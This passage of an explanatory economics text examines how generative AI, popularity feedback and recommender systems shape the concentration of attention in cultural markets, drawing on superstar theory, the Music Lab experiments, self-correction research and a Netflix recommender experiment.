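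These results support Rosen's prediction about scale, but they don't show whether the stars were more talented. Koenig traced television stars back to the 1940 census and found that most had already been among the best-paid entertainers. Their high pay could have reflected talent, which would fit Rosen's theory, or popularity, which would fit Adler's.

Larger audiences hardly raised top incomes in places with a single station, because no rival was bidding for the station's stars. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig added that superstar effects don't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one.

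Koenig's study of television shows what happens when each performer can reach more people. Generative AI mainly adds works, and recordings could already reach everyone before it. The effect of a much larger supply therefore needs a separate argument.

### What happens to a star when supply explodes

*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models makers who compete for a fixed amount of attention. They keep entering until the average product earns only what it cost to make. If that cost is *k* and an hour of attention earns *r*, the average product ends up with *k*/*r* hours, so cheaper production lowers the average audience without raising the average profit. For example, if an hour of listening earns 10 cents, a song that costs $1,000 needs 10,000 hours to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1, makers keep adding songs until the average song gets 10 hours.

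To divide attention among products of unequal quality, Catovic uses a standard formula from the study of consumer choice:

share of work *i* = e^(β*q*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β*q*ⱼ)

Here *q* is quality and β measures how strongly people respond to it. Catovic's full version adds the option of choosing nothing new. The table shows results from the simple formula for a star of quality 2 whose rivals all have quality 0, with β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

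| What people choose from | Star's share of attention |
|---|---|
| The star and 100 rivals | 6.9% |
| The star and 10,000 rivals | 0.07% |
| The star and nine rivals, picked by a curator | 45% |
| Ten works drawn at random from all 10,001 | 0.05% on average |
| The star and 10,000 rivals, β = 5 | 69% |
| The star and 10,000 rivals that closely resemble one another | 42% |

Without a curator, a hundredfold rise in the number of rivals almost eliminates the star's share of the audience. If a curator always shows the star with nine other works, the star gets 45% whether the catalogue holds a hundred works or a billion. Its share then depends on how many works the curator shows. It falls to 28% if the curator shows 20 works, and rises to 79% if an assistant names only three.

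The result depends on the curator putting the star on every list. If it fills the ten slots at random, the star rarely appears and does slightly worse than in the full catalogue. A short list concentrates attention only when many people see the same works on it. If everyone sees the star and the same nine rivals, each rival gets 6% of attention. If the curator instead rotates all 10,000 through those nine slots, each gets about 0.005%, while the star still gets 45%.

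In Rosen's model, listeners know how good every work is and choose the best, which corresponds to a very high β. At β = 5, the star still gets 69% of attention against 10,000 rivals, even without a curator. The low share in the second row therefore depends on people often choosing a weaker work, because of personal taste or because they can't tell the difference.

The formula also treats every new work as a distinct alternative, but 10,000 variations on one song would mostly take listeners from each other. The last row accounts for this using the substitution measure from Reimers and Waldfogel's book model, set at σ = 0.75. The 10,000 rivals then attract only as many people as ten distinct works would, and the star keeps 42%.

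The rivals in the table are all equally weak. If their quality instead follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 2.3% of them are better than the star, which is two or three works out of 100 and about 230 out of 10,000. A curator that keeps showing the same star then keeps attention concentrated on it even as the number of better works grows. In a real feed, people also notice the top slots more than the lower ones, which further favors the curator's first choice.

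App stores also have a large supply and few winners. Catovic reports that the Apple App Store holds about 1.9 million apps, while the average smartphone user uses about 30 a month. Among publishers that earn money there, the top 1% take about 94% of American revenue. These figures fit the theory but can't separate the effects of quality, popularity and the store's own rankings.

### The prediction of a shrinking middle

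The slots example has one star, and the other works are all equal. Real catalogues also contain works of middling popularity, and some economists expect these to lose the most. Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat (2012), in *Search, Design, and Market Structure*, study what happens when searching becomes easier. In their model, a consumer spends a little effort examining each product and stops at the first one that is good enough. Sellers differ in quality and choose either a broad, inoffensive design or a quirky one that some people love and others hate.

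With prices and designs held fixed, readers examine more books when search takes less effort. Suppose a random book is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to a given reader, and examining one takes effort equivalent to *c* on the same scale. The reader should stop at the first book worth at least 100 − √(200*c*). If *c* is 8, the threshold is 60 and the reader examines 2.5 books on average. Reducing *c* to 2 raises the threshold to 80 and the average to 5, so every book gets twice as many looks.

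| Book | Sales when a look costs 8 | Sales when a look costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, worth 85 to everyone | 250 | 500 |
| Middling, worth 70 to everyone | 250 | 0 |
| Niche, worth 95 to one reader in ten and under 50 to the rest | 25 | 50 |

The table is based on 100 readers for every book on the market, so the average book sells 100 copies in both cases. Middling books sell when readers get tired of searching and settle for one. When searching is easier, readers can be choosier, and nobody buys a middling book.

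In the full model, sellers respond by choosing either a broad or a niche design. High-quality sellers choose broad designs and low-quality sellers choose niche ones. As search gets easier, sellers of middling quality switch from broad to niche. They sell fewer copies at higher margins, and the readers they lose go partly to hits and partly to other niche products. The tail grows only if designs can vary widely relative to differences in quality. Books meet this condition better than new cars do, because many dealers sell identical cars.

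Bar-Isaac and colleagues illustrate the theory with book publishing before generative AI, though this example does not test it. The number of new titles grew by about 10% a year from 2002 to 2007 in a market of roughly constant size, while the *Harry Potter* books and *The Da Vinci Code* sold in unprecedented numbers.

AI could make search easier or harder, because a good curator helps people find something suitable but a flood of weak works makes it more difficult. In the model, consumers also examine products at random, whereas a recommender can show a middling work directly to the people who would like it. Zielnicki and colleagues found that Netflix's recommendations helped titles of middling popularity most.

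In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) also predict a shrinking middle, but of the quality range and for a different reason. In their model, the cost of human work rises with the square of its quality. AI can produce work cheaply at any quality up to a ceiling, but none above it. The least skilled creators leave the market. Those with moderate skill adopt AI and all produce at the ceiling, because making something slightly better by hand would cost much more and sell for only a little more. The most skilled continue without AI. This leaves a gap in quality just above the ceiling.

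Zhang and Zhang also simulated 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. Human creators nearly disappeared at first, and about 18% of the original number survived in the end. These figures are weak evidence about real markets because an automated search chose the simulation's settings, and it favoured human survival and penalised rapid extinction. The survival of a minority is therefore partly a result of how the settings were chosen.

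The gap depends on the ceiling on AI quality, which Zhang and Zhang set at 65% of the human level. As AI models improve, the gap should move up the quality range, and if they match the best human work, there would no longer be a basis for a separate human segment at the top. The pattern also isn't clear yet in real markets, since the growth in new books on Amazon brought gains below the top ranks.

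### Works made for an audience of one

Generative AI could also make a different song or story for every person. Stardom might then seem impossible, because no work would have more than one listener or reader. Rosen's theory partly supports this idea. In that theory, stars exist because one excellent performance can serve everyone more cheaply than many separate ones. If a separate work for each person costs almost nothing and fits that person better, sharing no longer saves money.

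Under Adler's theory, people have a reason to choose the same works even then. Listeners can't discuss a song that nobody else has heard, or read about it in the press. In the earlier example, a star of quality 10 was worth 14 points to someone whose friends all followed the star, so that person would choose the star over a personal song of quality 13.

However, a modest improvement in the generator of personal works can eliminate the star's whole audience. Suppose a personal song suits each listener better than the star's song by some number of points, and sharing the star's song with everyone else is worth 4 points. If the gains from personal songs are spread evenly from 0 to 3 points, nobody leaves the star. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 5, the 20% of listeners with gains above 4 leave. The star is then worth less to everyone who stays, so more people leave. After the second round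 36% have gone, and the process continues until nobody is left.

Actual audiences would probably change less abruptly. People can divide their time between personal and shared works, and groups of friends can keep a star popular among themselves. Personal works can also build consumption capital, since a listener can get to know a long series made for them alone. Personal works seem most likely to replace shared ones where people rarely discuss what they hear, such as music for sleep or study. Television dramas and novels that people discuss with friends should keep their shared audiences longer.

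The value of sharing is hard to estimate. Adler proposed estimating it from laws that require radio stations to play local music, such as France's 40% minimum for songs in French. If such a law spreads listening over more artists and record sales fall, the size of the drop might indicate how much listeners lose when they have fewer stars in common. But sales could also fall because people preferred the foreign songs.

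Stardom could also survive if people share something other than the finished work, such as a singer or a character. A million people might each hear a different song in the same singer's voice, or read a different story about the same character. The singer or character could then be a star even if no single song or story was a hit.

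## How early luck becomes lasting success: parallel-market experiments

In Adler's theory, an artist who gets slightly ahead by chance attracts more followers because of that lead. This is an example of cumulative advantage, in which works become more popular because they are already popular. A standard model of it, the Pólya urn, shows how far apart in popularity two identical works can end up by chance alone.

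### The Pólya urn

Suppose two equally good songs start with one play each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of all plays so far. The first listener is equally likely to pick either. If they pick song A, it then has two of the three plays, so the second listener picks it with probability 2/3.

After two listeners, the chance that both picked A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both picked B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one pick each. More generally, after *n* listeners, every number of picks for A from 0 to *n* is equally likely. Each sequence with *k* picks of A has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives the probability of *k* picks of A, which is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*.

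In the long run, A's share is therefore equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In half of all histories, the leader ends with more than three quarters of the plays, although the songs are identical. Each history also settles down, because each new listener has less effect on the shares. The first listener moves the chosen song's share from 50% to 67%, and the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If eight of the first ten listeners happen to pick A, B has only a 3% chance of finishing ahead. Someone who saw only one history would see stable market shares and might well take them for a sign of quality.

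Real listeners may follow popularity more or less closely than the urn assumes. To allow for this, modellers raise popularity to a power *g*. If song A has *a* plays and song B has *b*, the next listener picks A with probability

*a*^*g* / (*a*^*g* + *b*^*g*)

| *g* | Chance of picking a leader with 60% of plays | Chance of picking a leader with 90% of plays | Long-run result for two equal songs |
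|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 75% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | Any split, decided mostly by the first listeners |
| 2 | 69% | 99% | One song gets almost everything, and chance decides which |

The formula can also include a difference in appeal. If people who know nothing about popularity would pick A twice as often as B, 2*a*^*g* replaces *a*^*g*. When *g* is below 1, the ratio of A's plays to B's settles at 2^(1/(1 − *g*)) to 1, where new picks split in the same ratio as past plays. That is 2 to 1 if people ignore popularity (*g* = 0), 4 to 1 if *g* is 0.5 and 32 to 1 if *g* is 0.8. The more appealing song always ends up ahead, but when *g* is above 0 its lead is larger than the difference in appeal.

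When *g* is above 1, a worse song can keep an early lead for good. If *g* is 1.5, for example, the worse song, B, tends to pull further ahead of A once it has more than four times as many plays. Whether early luck lasts therefore depends on how strongly people respond to popularity, and finding that out requires observing more than one history of the same market.

### Music Lab

Salganik and colleagues built a website called Music Lab to produce such histories. They took 48 songs from a site where little-known bands posted their music, after dropping bands that had toured widely or had many page views. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands or songs. Most of the 14,341 participants were American teenagers and young adults who came from a youth website between October 2004 and March 2005.

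Each participant saw a menu of the 48 songs. Clicking a song played it, and the participant then rated it and decided whether to download it. The researchers randomly assigned 20% of participants to an independent world, where the menu gave only the names of bands and songs. The other 80% went to eight influence worlds, where the menu also showed how many times each song had been downloaded in that world. All counts started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent world measures its intrinsic appeal, meaning its share of choices when nobody can see what others chose.

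The team ran this design twice, with different displays. In the random-order experiment, with 7,149 participants, songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the sorted experiment, with 7,192 participants, the influence worlds listed songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, each influence world had about 700 participants and each independent world about 1,400. Participants played a median of one song and downloaded a median of zero.

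The researchers measured inequality within each world by the Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of downloads. Unpredictability compares the same song in different worlds. If *m*ᵢⱼ is song *i*'s share of downloads in world *j* and *S* is the number of songs, then

*u*ᵢ = average of |*m*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds *j* and *k*

*U* = (1 / *S*) × Σᵢ *u*ᵢ

For example, a song with shares of 2%, 2% and 6% in three worlds has differences of 0, 4 and 4 percentage points, so its *u*, the average difference, is 2.7 points. Multiplying *U*, the average *u* across songs, by half the number of songs gives the share of downloads that goes to different songs in another world. For 48 identical songs in a Pólya urn, *U* is about 0.021, so about half of all choices would go to different songs in another run.

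Even two groups of people who choose independently will differ a little by chance. To measure this difference, the researchers split the independent world into two random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

The supplement shows the results only as charts, but *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives most of the numbers. The 8% in the table is the average across all songs in the independent worlds.

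| | No counts | Counts, random order | Counts, sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Range across influence worlds | – | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Chance of playing the most popular song | 8% | 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | 8% | 7% | 5% |

Every sorted world was more unequal than every random-order world. In both experiments, unpredictability was higher in the influence worlds than in the independent ones. It was about 50% higher in the sorted experiment than in the random-order experiment, although that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

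Intrinsic appeal still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Van de Rijt noted in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that the same song came first in seven of the eight sorted worlds. In the eighth, an otherwise unremarkable song beat it. Luck therefore affected a good song's winning margin and the order of the songs in the middle more than it affected which song came first.

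The comparison between the two displays is weaker than the comparison between worlds, because the researchers didn't assign people to displays at random. Women made up 36% of participants in the random-order experiment and 74% in the sorted one, and the layout changed from a grid to a column along with the order. Tastes still seem to have been much the same, since the songs' average ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

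Salganik and Watts then repeated the sorted design with 2,930 older and more international participants, in two influence worlds and one independent world. Inequality was similar, but some of the successful songs were different. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the younger participants' eight worlds, but now came fifth and sixth. Unpredictability appeared lower this time, probably because people in the influence worlds played 7.2 songs each instead of 3.5, so good songs were less likely to escape notice.

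Music Lab probably understates the effect of luck in real markets. Participants couldn't discuss the songs, nobody advertised them, and the catalogue had only 48 songs. Salganik and colleagues expected a larger catalogue to increase both inequality and unpredictability if people still sampled only a few songs. Generated works enlarge the catalogue in this way. The experiment could also overstate the effect of luck, because people who play one free song and leave have little reason to search for the best one and may rely on download counts more than people who care about the result.

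### False counts and random head starts

All songs in Music Lab started equal, so a popular song's lead could come from merit as well as luck. To separate the two, researchers have given works a lead they did not earn.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let two worlds run for a while and then inverted the download counts. The most popular of the 48 songs swapped its count and place on the list with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Participants followed the false counts and at first downloaded the promoted songs more than their appeal warranted. The inversion weakened the link between appeal and popularity. It also reduced total downloads, so it harmed listeners as well as the demoted bands.

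The false order did not hold, however. Van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 of 24 pairs in which the inversion had put the less appealing song ahead, and found that the better song gained on its rival in every one. Among the second half of participants, the original leader beat the song that had replaced it by 99 downloads to 58 in one world. In the other world, the two songs were practically tied, at 75 to 74.

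Field experiments have tested the effect of random head starts on real platforms. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave each of more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote. According to the summary in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments given a positive vote were more likely to attract further positive votes. Comments given a negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out.

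Van de Rijt and three colleagues (2014) gave new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter zero, one or four donations. Projects that received four attracted 8.2 times as many further donations as those that received none, and 1.9 times as many as those that received one, though the difference between one and four could be due to chance. The groups did not differ in how many projects reached their funding goal.

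The same team gave positive ratings to product reviews on another site, Epinions. Reviews given four of these ratings then received 19% more positive ratings than reviews given none, and 9% fewer than reviews given one.

Because the head starts were random, the extra success they brought was due to luck. On Kickstarter, the benefit grew more slowly than the head start. The first donation multiplied later donations by about 4.3, and the next three together multiplied them by only another 1.9. In the urn formula, a fourfold lead that brings 1.9 times as many donations corresponds to a *g* of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because Kickstarter projects do not compete in pairs, but it is well below 1, the value at which an arbitrary lead persists.

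### Choosing to listen and choosing to download

To download a song in Music Lab, participants had to play it and then decide to keep it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data with a model that separates these two decisions. They concluded that other people's choices affected only the decision to play a song, which would mean that popularity didn't change whether people liked it. According to MIT News, the share of listeners who downloaded a given song after playing it was consistent across worlds.

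A song's position in a sorted list can create large differences in success even if nobody's judgement of the songs changes. Suppose 30% of those who play song A download it, while 60% of those who play song B do. If A is at the top of the list and half of all participants play it, 15 in 100 participants download it. If B is in the middle and 5% play it, 3 in 100 download it. The better song then gets a fifth as many downloads. If the two songs were next to each other, about equally many people would play them, and B would soon overtake A.

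Krumme and colleagues also pointed to the role of placement. Alex Pentland, one of the four researchers, compared it to a country store in 1904 putting certain goods at the front. But placement can't be the whole explanation. In the random-order experiment, a song's position had nothing to do with its popularity, yet people were about three times as likely to play the most popular song as an average one. Outcomes were also still less predictable than when no counts were shown.

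This reanalysis suggests that popularity in Music Lab mainly changed which songs people tried. If so, curators can still find evidence of quality in the number of downloads per listen. Had popularity changed people's tastes, curators could do little to recover their original preferences from their behaviour. Krumme and colleagues also expected good songs to rise gradually even in a list sorted by total downloads, because each play of a good song is more likely to lead to a download, but they could not say how long this would take.

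### The case for self-correction

Self-correction occurs when popularity moves back towards intrinsic appeal as choices accumulate. Van de Rijt argues that this normally happens when people can see what others chose but remain free to choose anything. For a worse option to stay ahead, each new person must choose it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. If 95% of earlier people chose it but only 55% of the next ones do, its share falls. Later people see this smaller share, so even fewer of them choose it.

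Van de Rijt checked this condition against earlier experiments that had promoted an option no better than its rival. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answered. In a later experiment, participants tasted identical wines after seeing false ratings. In another, they drew a coloured ball and guessed which of two urns it came from, knowing what others had guessed.

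| Experiment | Earlier choices for the promoted option | Later choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong line, everyone agreeing | 100% | 37% |
| Wrong line, after one correct answer | 88% | 9% |
| Wrong urn | 90% | 77% |
| Two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Petitions with over a million or under 100 signatures | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter, four donations or one | 80% | 66% |

In every case people followed the crowd to some extent, but less than the condition requires. Each case covers only a single step, however, so an option could in principle lose part of its lead and then stabilise while still ahead.

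The Music Lab data contain longer sequences. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the songs' popularity in each half matched their intrinsic appeal. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the calculation as a benchmark for their AI agents. The match improved in 15 of the 16 human worlds, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.633 to 0.773 in the random-order experiment and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the sorted one. It improved much less consistently among the AI agents.

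Even people who choose independently would not reproduce the appeal ranking exactly, because a few hundred downloads are a small sample. Van de Rijt estimated that independent choices would have given correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 in the later halves. By that standard, correction was almost complete in the random-order worlds. It was still incomplete in the sorted worlds, and in one of them the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46.

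Salganik and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion from the same worlds. Inequality and unpredictability levelled off before the experiment ended, so the researchers expected that more participants would have changed little. But cumulative totals change slowly once they are large, so a world where new choices have already moved towards the better songs can look almost as settled as a Pólya urn that will never change. Later choices are therefore better evidence than totals of where a market is heading.

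To see how the process ends, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people recruited online. They made seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, song fragments and environmental proposals. The options in each pair were close in popularity. Without information about others' choices, between 31% and 41% of people chose the less popular one. Van de Rijt then showed a different group false counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices. The first 100 people in that group chose it about half the time, and later participants chose it less often. The originally more popular option eventually took the lead in all seven pairs.

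The response of the first 100 people corresponds to a *g* between about 0.2 and 0.5 in the urn formula that includes appeal. At these values, popularity exaggerates differences in quality but does not reverse them. Sociologists call this weak social construction, as opposed to strong social construction, in which a worse option stays ahead. Van de Rijt's argument is therefore consistent with much of the inequality found in Music Lab, but it counts against the idea that the order of the winners is arbitrary in the long run.

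### When correction fails

Self-correction requires people to come across the better option. Van de Rijt tested this by adding a condition in which people were more likely to come across popular options. Each newcomer learned only of the options that two randomly chosen earlier people had picked. If both had picked the same option, the newcomer got it automatically.

Suppose a share *p* of past choices went to the worse option, and people who see both options pick the worse one with probability *c*. With probability *p*² the newcomer sees only the worse option, and with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) the newcomer sees both. The worse option's share of new choices is then

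*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*c*

This is smaller than *p* only if *c* is below one half. In a choice between fictional election candidates, 54% of those who saw both options picked the worse one, and in a choice between environmental proposals, 55% did. Of the seven cases, these were the only two in which the worse option locked in.

Correction is also much slower when exposure follows popularity. Suppose the worse option has 93% of past choices (*p*), and 40% of people who see both options choose it (*c*). It still gets 92% of new choices, whereas it would get 40% if everyone saw both options.

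Many curators restrict exposure more severely than this. A feed that shows only the ten most-played songs gives the eleventh no plays, so the eleventh can't overtake the tenth however good it is. A list sorted by popularity is less strict, because people can scroll down and neighbouring songs get similar exposure. But the first participants' choices still had a strong effect in Music Lab's sorted worlds. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well a song's intrinsic appeal and its share of downloads among the first 30 participants predicted its success there.

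| Correlation with a song's success | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic appeal | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Share among the first 30 participants | 0.32 | 0.72 |

In the sorted worlds, the first 30 people made about 42 downloads between them, fewer than one per song. Those downloads predicted the choices of the next 700 or so people better than the songs' intrinsic appeal did. The early choices partly reflected appeal too, so luck doesn't explain all of their predictive power. But appeal was the better predictor when the songs were listed in random order, which suggests that the sorted list made the early choices so influential.

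Correction also takes time. In van de Rijt's experiment, the false counts gave the worse option a lead of roughly 110 choices. If 60% of newcomers choose the better option, it gains 20 choices on its rival for every 100 people, so closing the gap takes about 550 people. Many new works never reach that many. News, and songs tied to a season or trend, may lose their audience before correction is complete. A false lead can also be worth buying even if it is temporary, because it brings real sales while it lasts.

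Correction may fail even with full exposure if popularity makes the work itself more valuable, as in Adler's theory. Van de Rijt compares this to the adoption of technologies that work better when more people use them.

Salganik and colleagues also expected success to be less unequal but more unpredictable when works are closer in quality. The audience loses least from an arbitrary winner in that case.

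### When makers can see what is popular

In all these experiments, the works were fixed in advance, but in real markets makers also see what succeeds and respond to it. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, included this response in an experiment with 1,008 participants. Each market, or chain, began with one black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. A participant looked at up to 12 of the latest images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 pixels and added the result to the chain. The next participant did the same, and so on for 60 rounds.

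The researchers ran 128 chains in pairs, with both chains in each pair starting from the same image. In one chain of each pair, participants could see how often earlier people had picked each image. The researchers asked everyone to try to make an image that later participants would pick. Copying a popular style might help, but it also meant competing with many similar images.

Visible popularity made the images less diverse in pixels, meaning and ancestry. It also slowed change, so the starting image influenced a chain for longer. Success became more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61 without visible popularity. A statistical model of people's choices suggests that those who followed popularity would otherwise have picked largely at random, since choices based on the images themselves were about as common in both conditions.

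Participants who saw how popular images were also edited more cautiously. The odds that they turned an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and the odds that they extended a pattern already in it were 18% higher. Caution may not be the only reason, because seeing popularity also changed which images people started from, and people may be more likely to extend some images than others.

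A separate group of people rated the images. Through the first 48 rounds, images from chains with visible popularity scored lower for aesthetics and creativity. In the last 12 rounds the difference shrank and may have reversed, but the reversal could be due to chance (p = 0.14 for aesthetics).

Gautheron and colleagues offer a possible explanation for a reversal. If 30 of an image's 100 features are right and the rest are wrong, a random change improves it 70% of the time, so bold editing helps. If 90 are right, a random change makes it worse 90% of the time, so caution preserves what earlier people got right. Visible popularity might therefore slow the development of a new style but help preserve a mature one.

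The experiment revealed a harm that Music Lab could not detect. When everyone imitates the early hits, some songs are never made, so a market can't correct their ranking as it can for existing songs. The size of this harm outside the laboratory remains uncertain, since professional artists see how their own work performs and can change far more than 24 pixels.

### Hiding counts and randomising order

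Music Lab gives an idea of what a curator could gain by hiding popularity. The average Gini coefficient was 0.50 when songs were sorted by popularity with counts shown, 0.34 when they were in random order with counts, and 0.19 when they were in random order without counts. Sorting and counts each accounted for about half of the extra inequality. Hiding popularity can't remove the remaining 0.19, which reflects differences in appeal and some sampling noise.

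Many feeds rank works by popularity or engagement, and could hide the counts while keeping that ranking. The Music Lab experiments did not test this arrangement. But Hashemi and colleagues found that participants in the independent world of the sorted experiment strongly favoured songs near the top, even though the order was random. Hiding like counts while still sorting by likes would therefore leave an important part of the feedback intact.

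Hiding counts also deprives people of useful information. The table gives the percentage of plays that led to a download, a rough measure of how well people found songs they liked.

| Experiment | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| Sorted by downloads | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| Sorted by downloads, older participants | 14.3% | 19.3% |

The gain from guidance was small in the first two experiments. It was larger among the older participants, who liked fewer of the songs and so needed more help finding good ones, though some of them may have downloaded a song just because others had. Guidance should matter more in a catalogue of thousands of mostly weak works than among 48 songs, and a fully random order there would waste most people's time.

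A curator can avoid much of this problem by hiding popularity counts only at the beginning. Suppose 60% of people prefer song B to song A. If the first listener's choice decides which song gets the lead, B gets it 60% of the time. If the curator instead shows both songs in random order without counts and gives the lead to the one most listeners choose, B gets it 75% of the time with 11 listeners, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. The curator can then reveal the counts, which give later listeners useful information that depends little on luck.

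Another option is to rank songs by downloads per listen instead of total downloads, as Krumme and colleagues' results suggest, according to MIT News. Being played more often would then not raise a song's rank, so an early lead in exposure would not lead to more exposure. But the rate is unreliable for songs that few people have heard. A song gets a perfect score if its only listener downloads it, and a song that nobody plays has no score. The ranking therefore works only if the curator first gives every song a reasonable number of listeners.

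## How recommender systems spread or concentrate attention

Ranking songs by downloads per listen gives everyone the same list. A personalised recommender tailors the list to each listener, but it also does poorly at recommending works that few people have tried.

### From past behaviour to a ranking

A recommender starts from a table with a row for every user and a column for every work. The cells hold ratings or, more often, records of plays and purchases. Typically only 1 to 5% of the cells are filled (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence recommendations*), and the system has to predict the rest.

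Collaborative filtering makes these predictions from other people's behaviour. A simple version finds the users whose histories most resemble Ann's and suggests what they liked. Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years ago, represents each person and each work with a few numbers. If Ann's numbers are (2, 1) and a film's are (1, 2), the predicted rating is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to the known ratings. Newer systems use neural networks that take a person's whole viewing history as input, but they also learn from recorded behaviour.

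Content-based filtering compares the works themselves, for example by genre, wording or sound. It can recommend a work that has no audience yet, but only as well as those attributes capture what people care about. Many systems combine both methods.

The predictions then become a ranking, much as in X's feed. On Netflix's homepage, one algorithm selects and orders the rows, and others order the titles within each row. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, most users who engage with the recommendations do so within the first five titles of the first five rows, which hold 25 of the about 7,000 titles in the American catalogue.

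The system then adds people's responses to the table and retrains on it, without learning how they would have responded to the works it didn't show.

### Where popularity bias enters

Popularity bias is a curator's tendency to show popular works more often than users' tastes warrant. It can begin as early as the candidate search, because a pure collaborative filter can't retrieve a work that nobody has chosen yet.

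The prediction step adds a less obvious bias. Aridor and colleagues explain it with a simplified recommender that knows how appealing each title is on average but has only a noisy signal of each person's taste. Its best estimate of a title's value to one person is

estimate = average appeal + *w* × signal of personal taste

*w* = *ασ*² / (1 + *ασ*²)

Here *σ*² measures how much tastes vary, and *α* measures how precise the signal is. Precision rises with the quality of the technology and with the amount of data about the title. The weight *w* is therefore close to 1 for a hit and close to 0 for a title that few people have watched.

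Suppose a hit, a middling film and an obscure film have average appeals of 6, 5 and 4 points and weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Ann likes the hit 1 point more than average and the middling film 3 points more than average. Ben's liking for the hit is average, but he likes the obscure film 5 points more than average. For simplicity, the signals in this example are exactly right.

| Person | Film | True value | Estimate | Estimate if data are three times as precise |
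|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hit | 7 | 6.90 | 6.96 |
| Ann | Middling | 8 | 6.50 | 7.25 |
| Ben | Hit | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Ben | Obscure | 9 | 4.50 | 5.25 |

Ann would prefer the middling film, but the system recommends the hit because its data about the hit are less noisy. With a weight of 0.9 for both films, the middling one would score 7.7 and be recommended. Tripling the precision of the data is enough to correct Ann's recommendation, but Ben would get the obscure film only if the data became more than six times as precise.

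A recommender makes better choices on average if it discounts weak signals. When there is little evidence, most people who seem to love an obscure film actually like it about as much as anyone else does.

Noise doesn't always favour the majority's taste, however. Suppose 20% of listeners prefer jazz and 80% prefer pop, and the system has one clue about each listener's taste. If the clue is right 90% of the time, 26% of listeners look like jazz fans, and 69% of those really are, so the system plays jazz to all 26%, more than the 20% who prefer it. If the clue is right only 75% of the time, most apparent jazz fans actually prefer pop, so the system plays pop to everyone.

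Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, shows that in a two-group model of this kind, the minority's content can get anything from no exposure to twice the minority's share of the audience. Haupt also states that exposure can't exceed the minority's share when errors are symmetric, but the 90% case is a counterexample. Heavy noise does reliably hurt minority tastes.

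Ordering magnifies small differences in the estimates. If the hit scores slightly higher than another film for each of 1,000 people, it takes the top slot for all 1,000. Retraining can then make the lead last. People are more likely to interact with items they see more often, and *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Pires, 2025) calls this exposure bias. The extra interactions with the hit make the data about it still more precise, while the other film's data hardly improve.

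### The Netflix experiment

If noisy data cause much of the popularity bias, better algorithms should reduce it. Aridor and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group used the pre-test recommender throughout, while the other used the regular version, which Netflix kept improving.

The improvements were routine, and none targeted titles by popularity. Engineers changed the ranking models' design, training and data, and the weight given to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. They also added specialised models for parts of the interface.

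| Measure | Improving system compared with frozen one |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for 30 minutes or to the end on the first day | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |

Both recommendations and plays shifted from the top 5% of titles to the next 45%, with almost no change for the bottom half. Plays became only slightly less concentrated. The 1.2% drop in their HHI is equivalent to going from, for example, 500 equally popular titles to 506. Recommendations changed more than plays, as one would expect when people can still search for a hit or continue a series they have already started.

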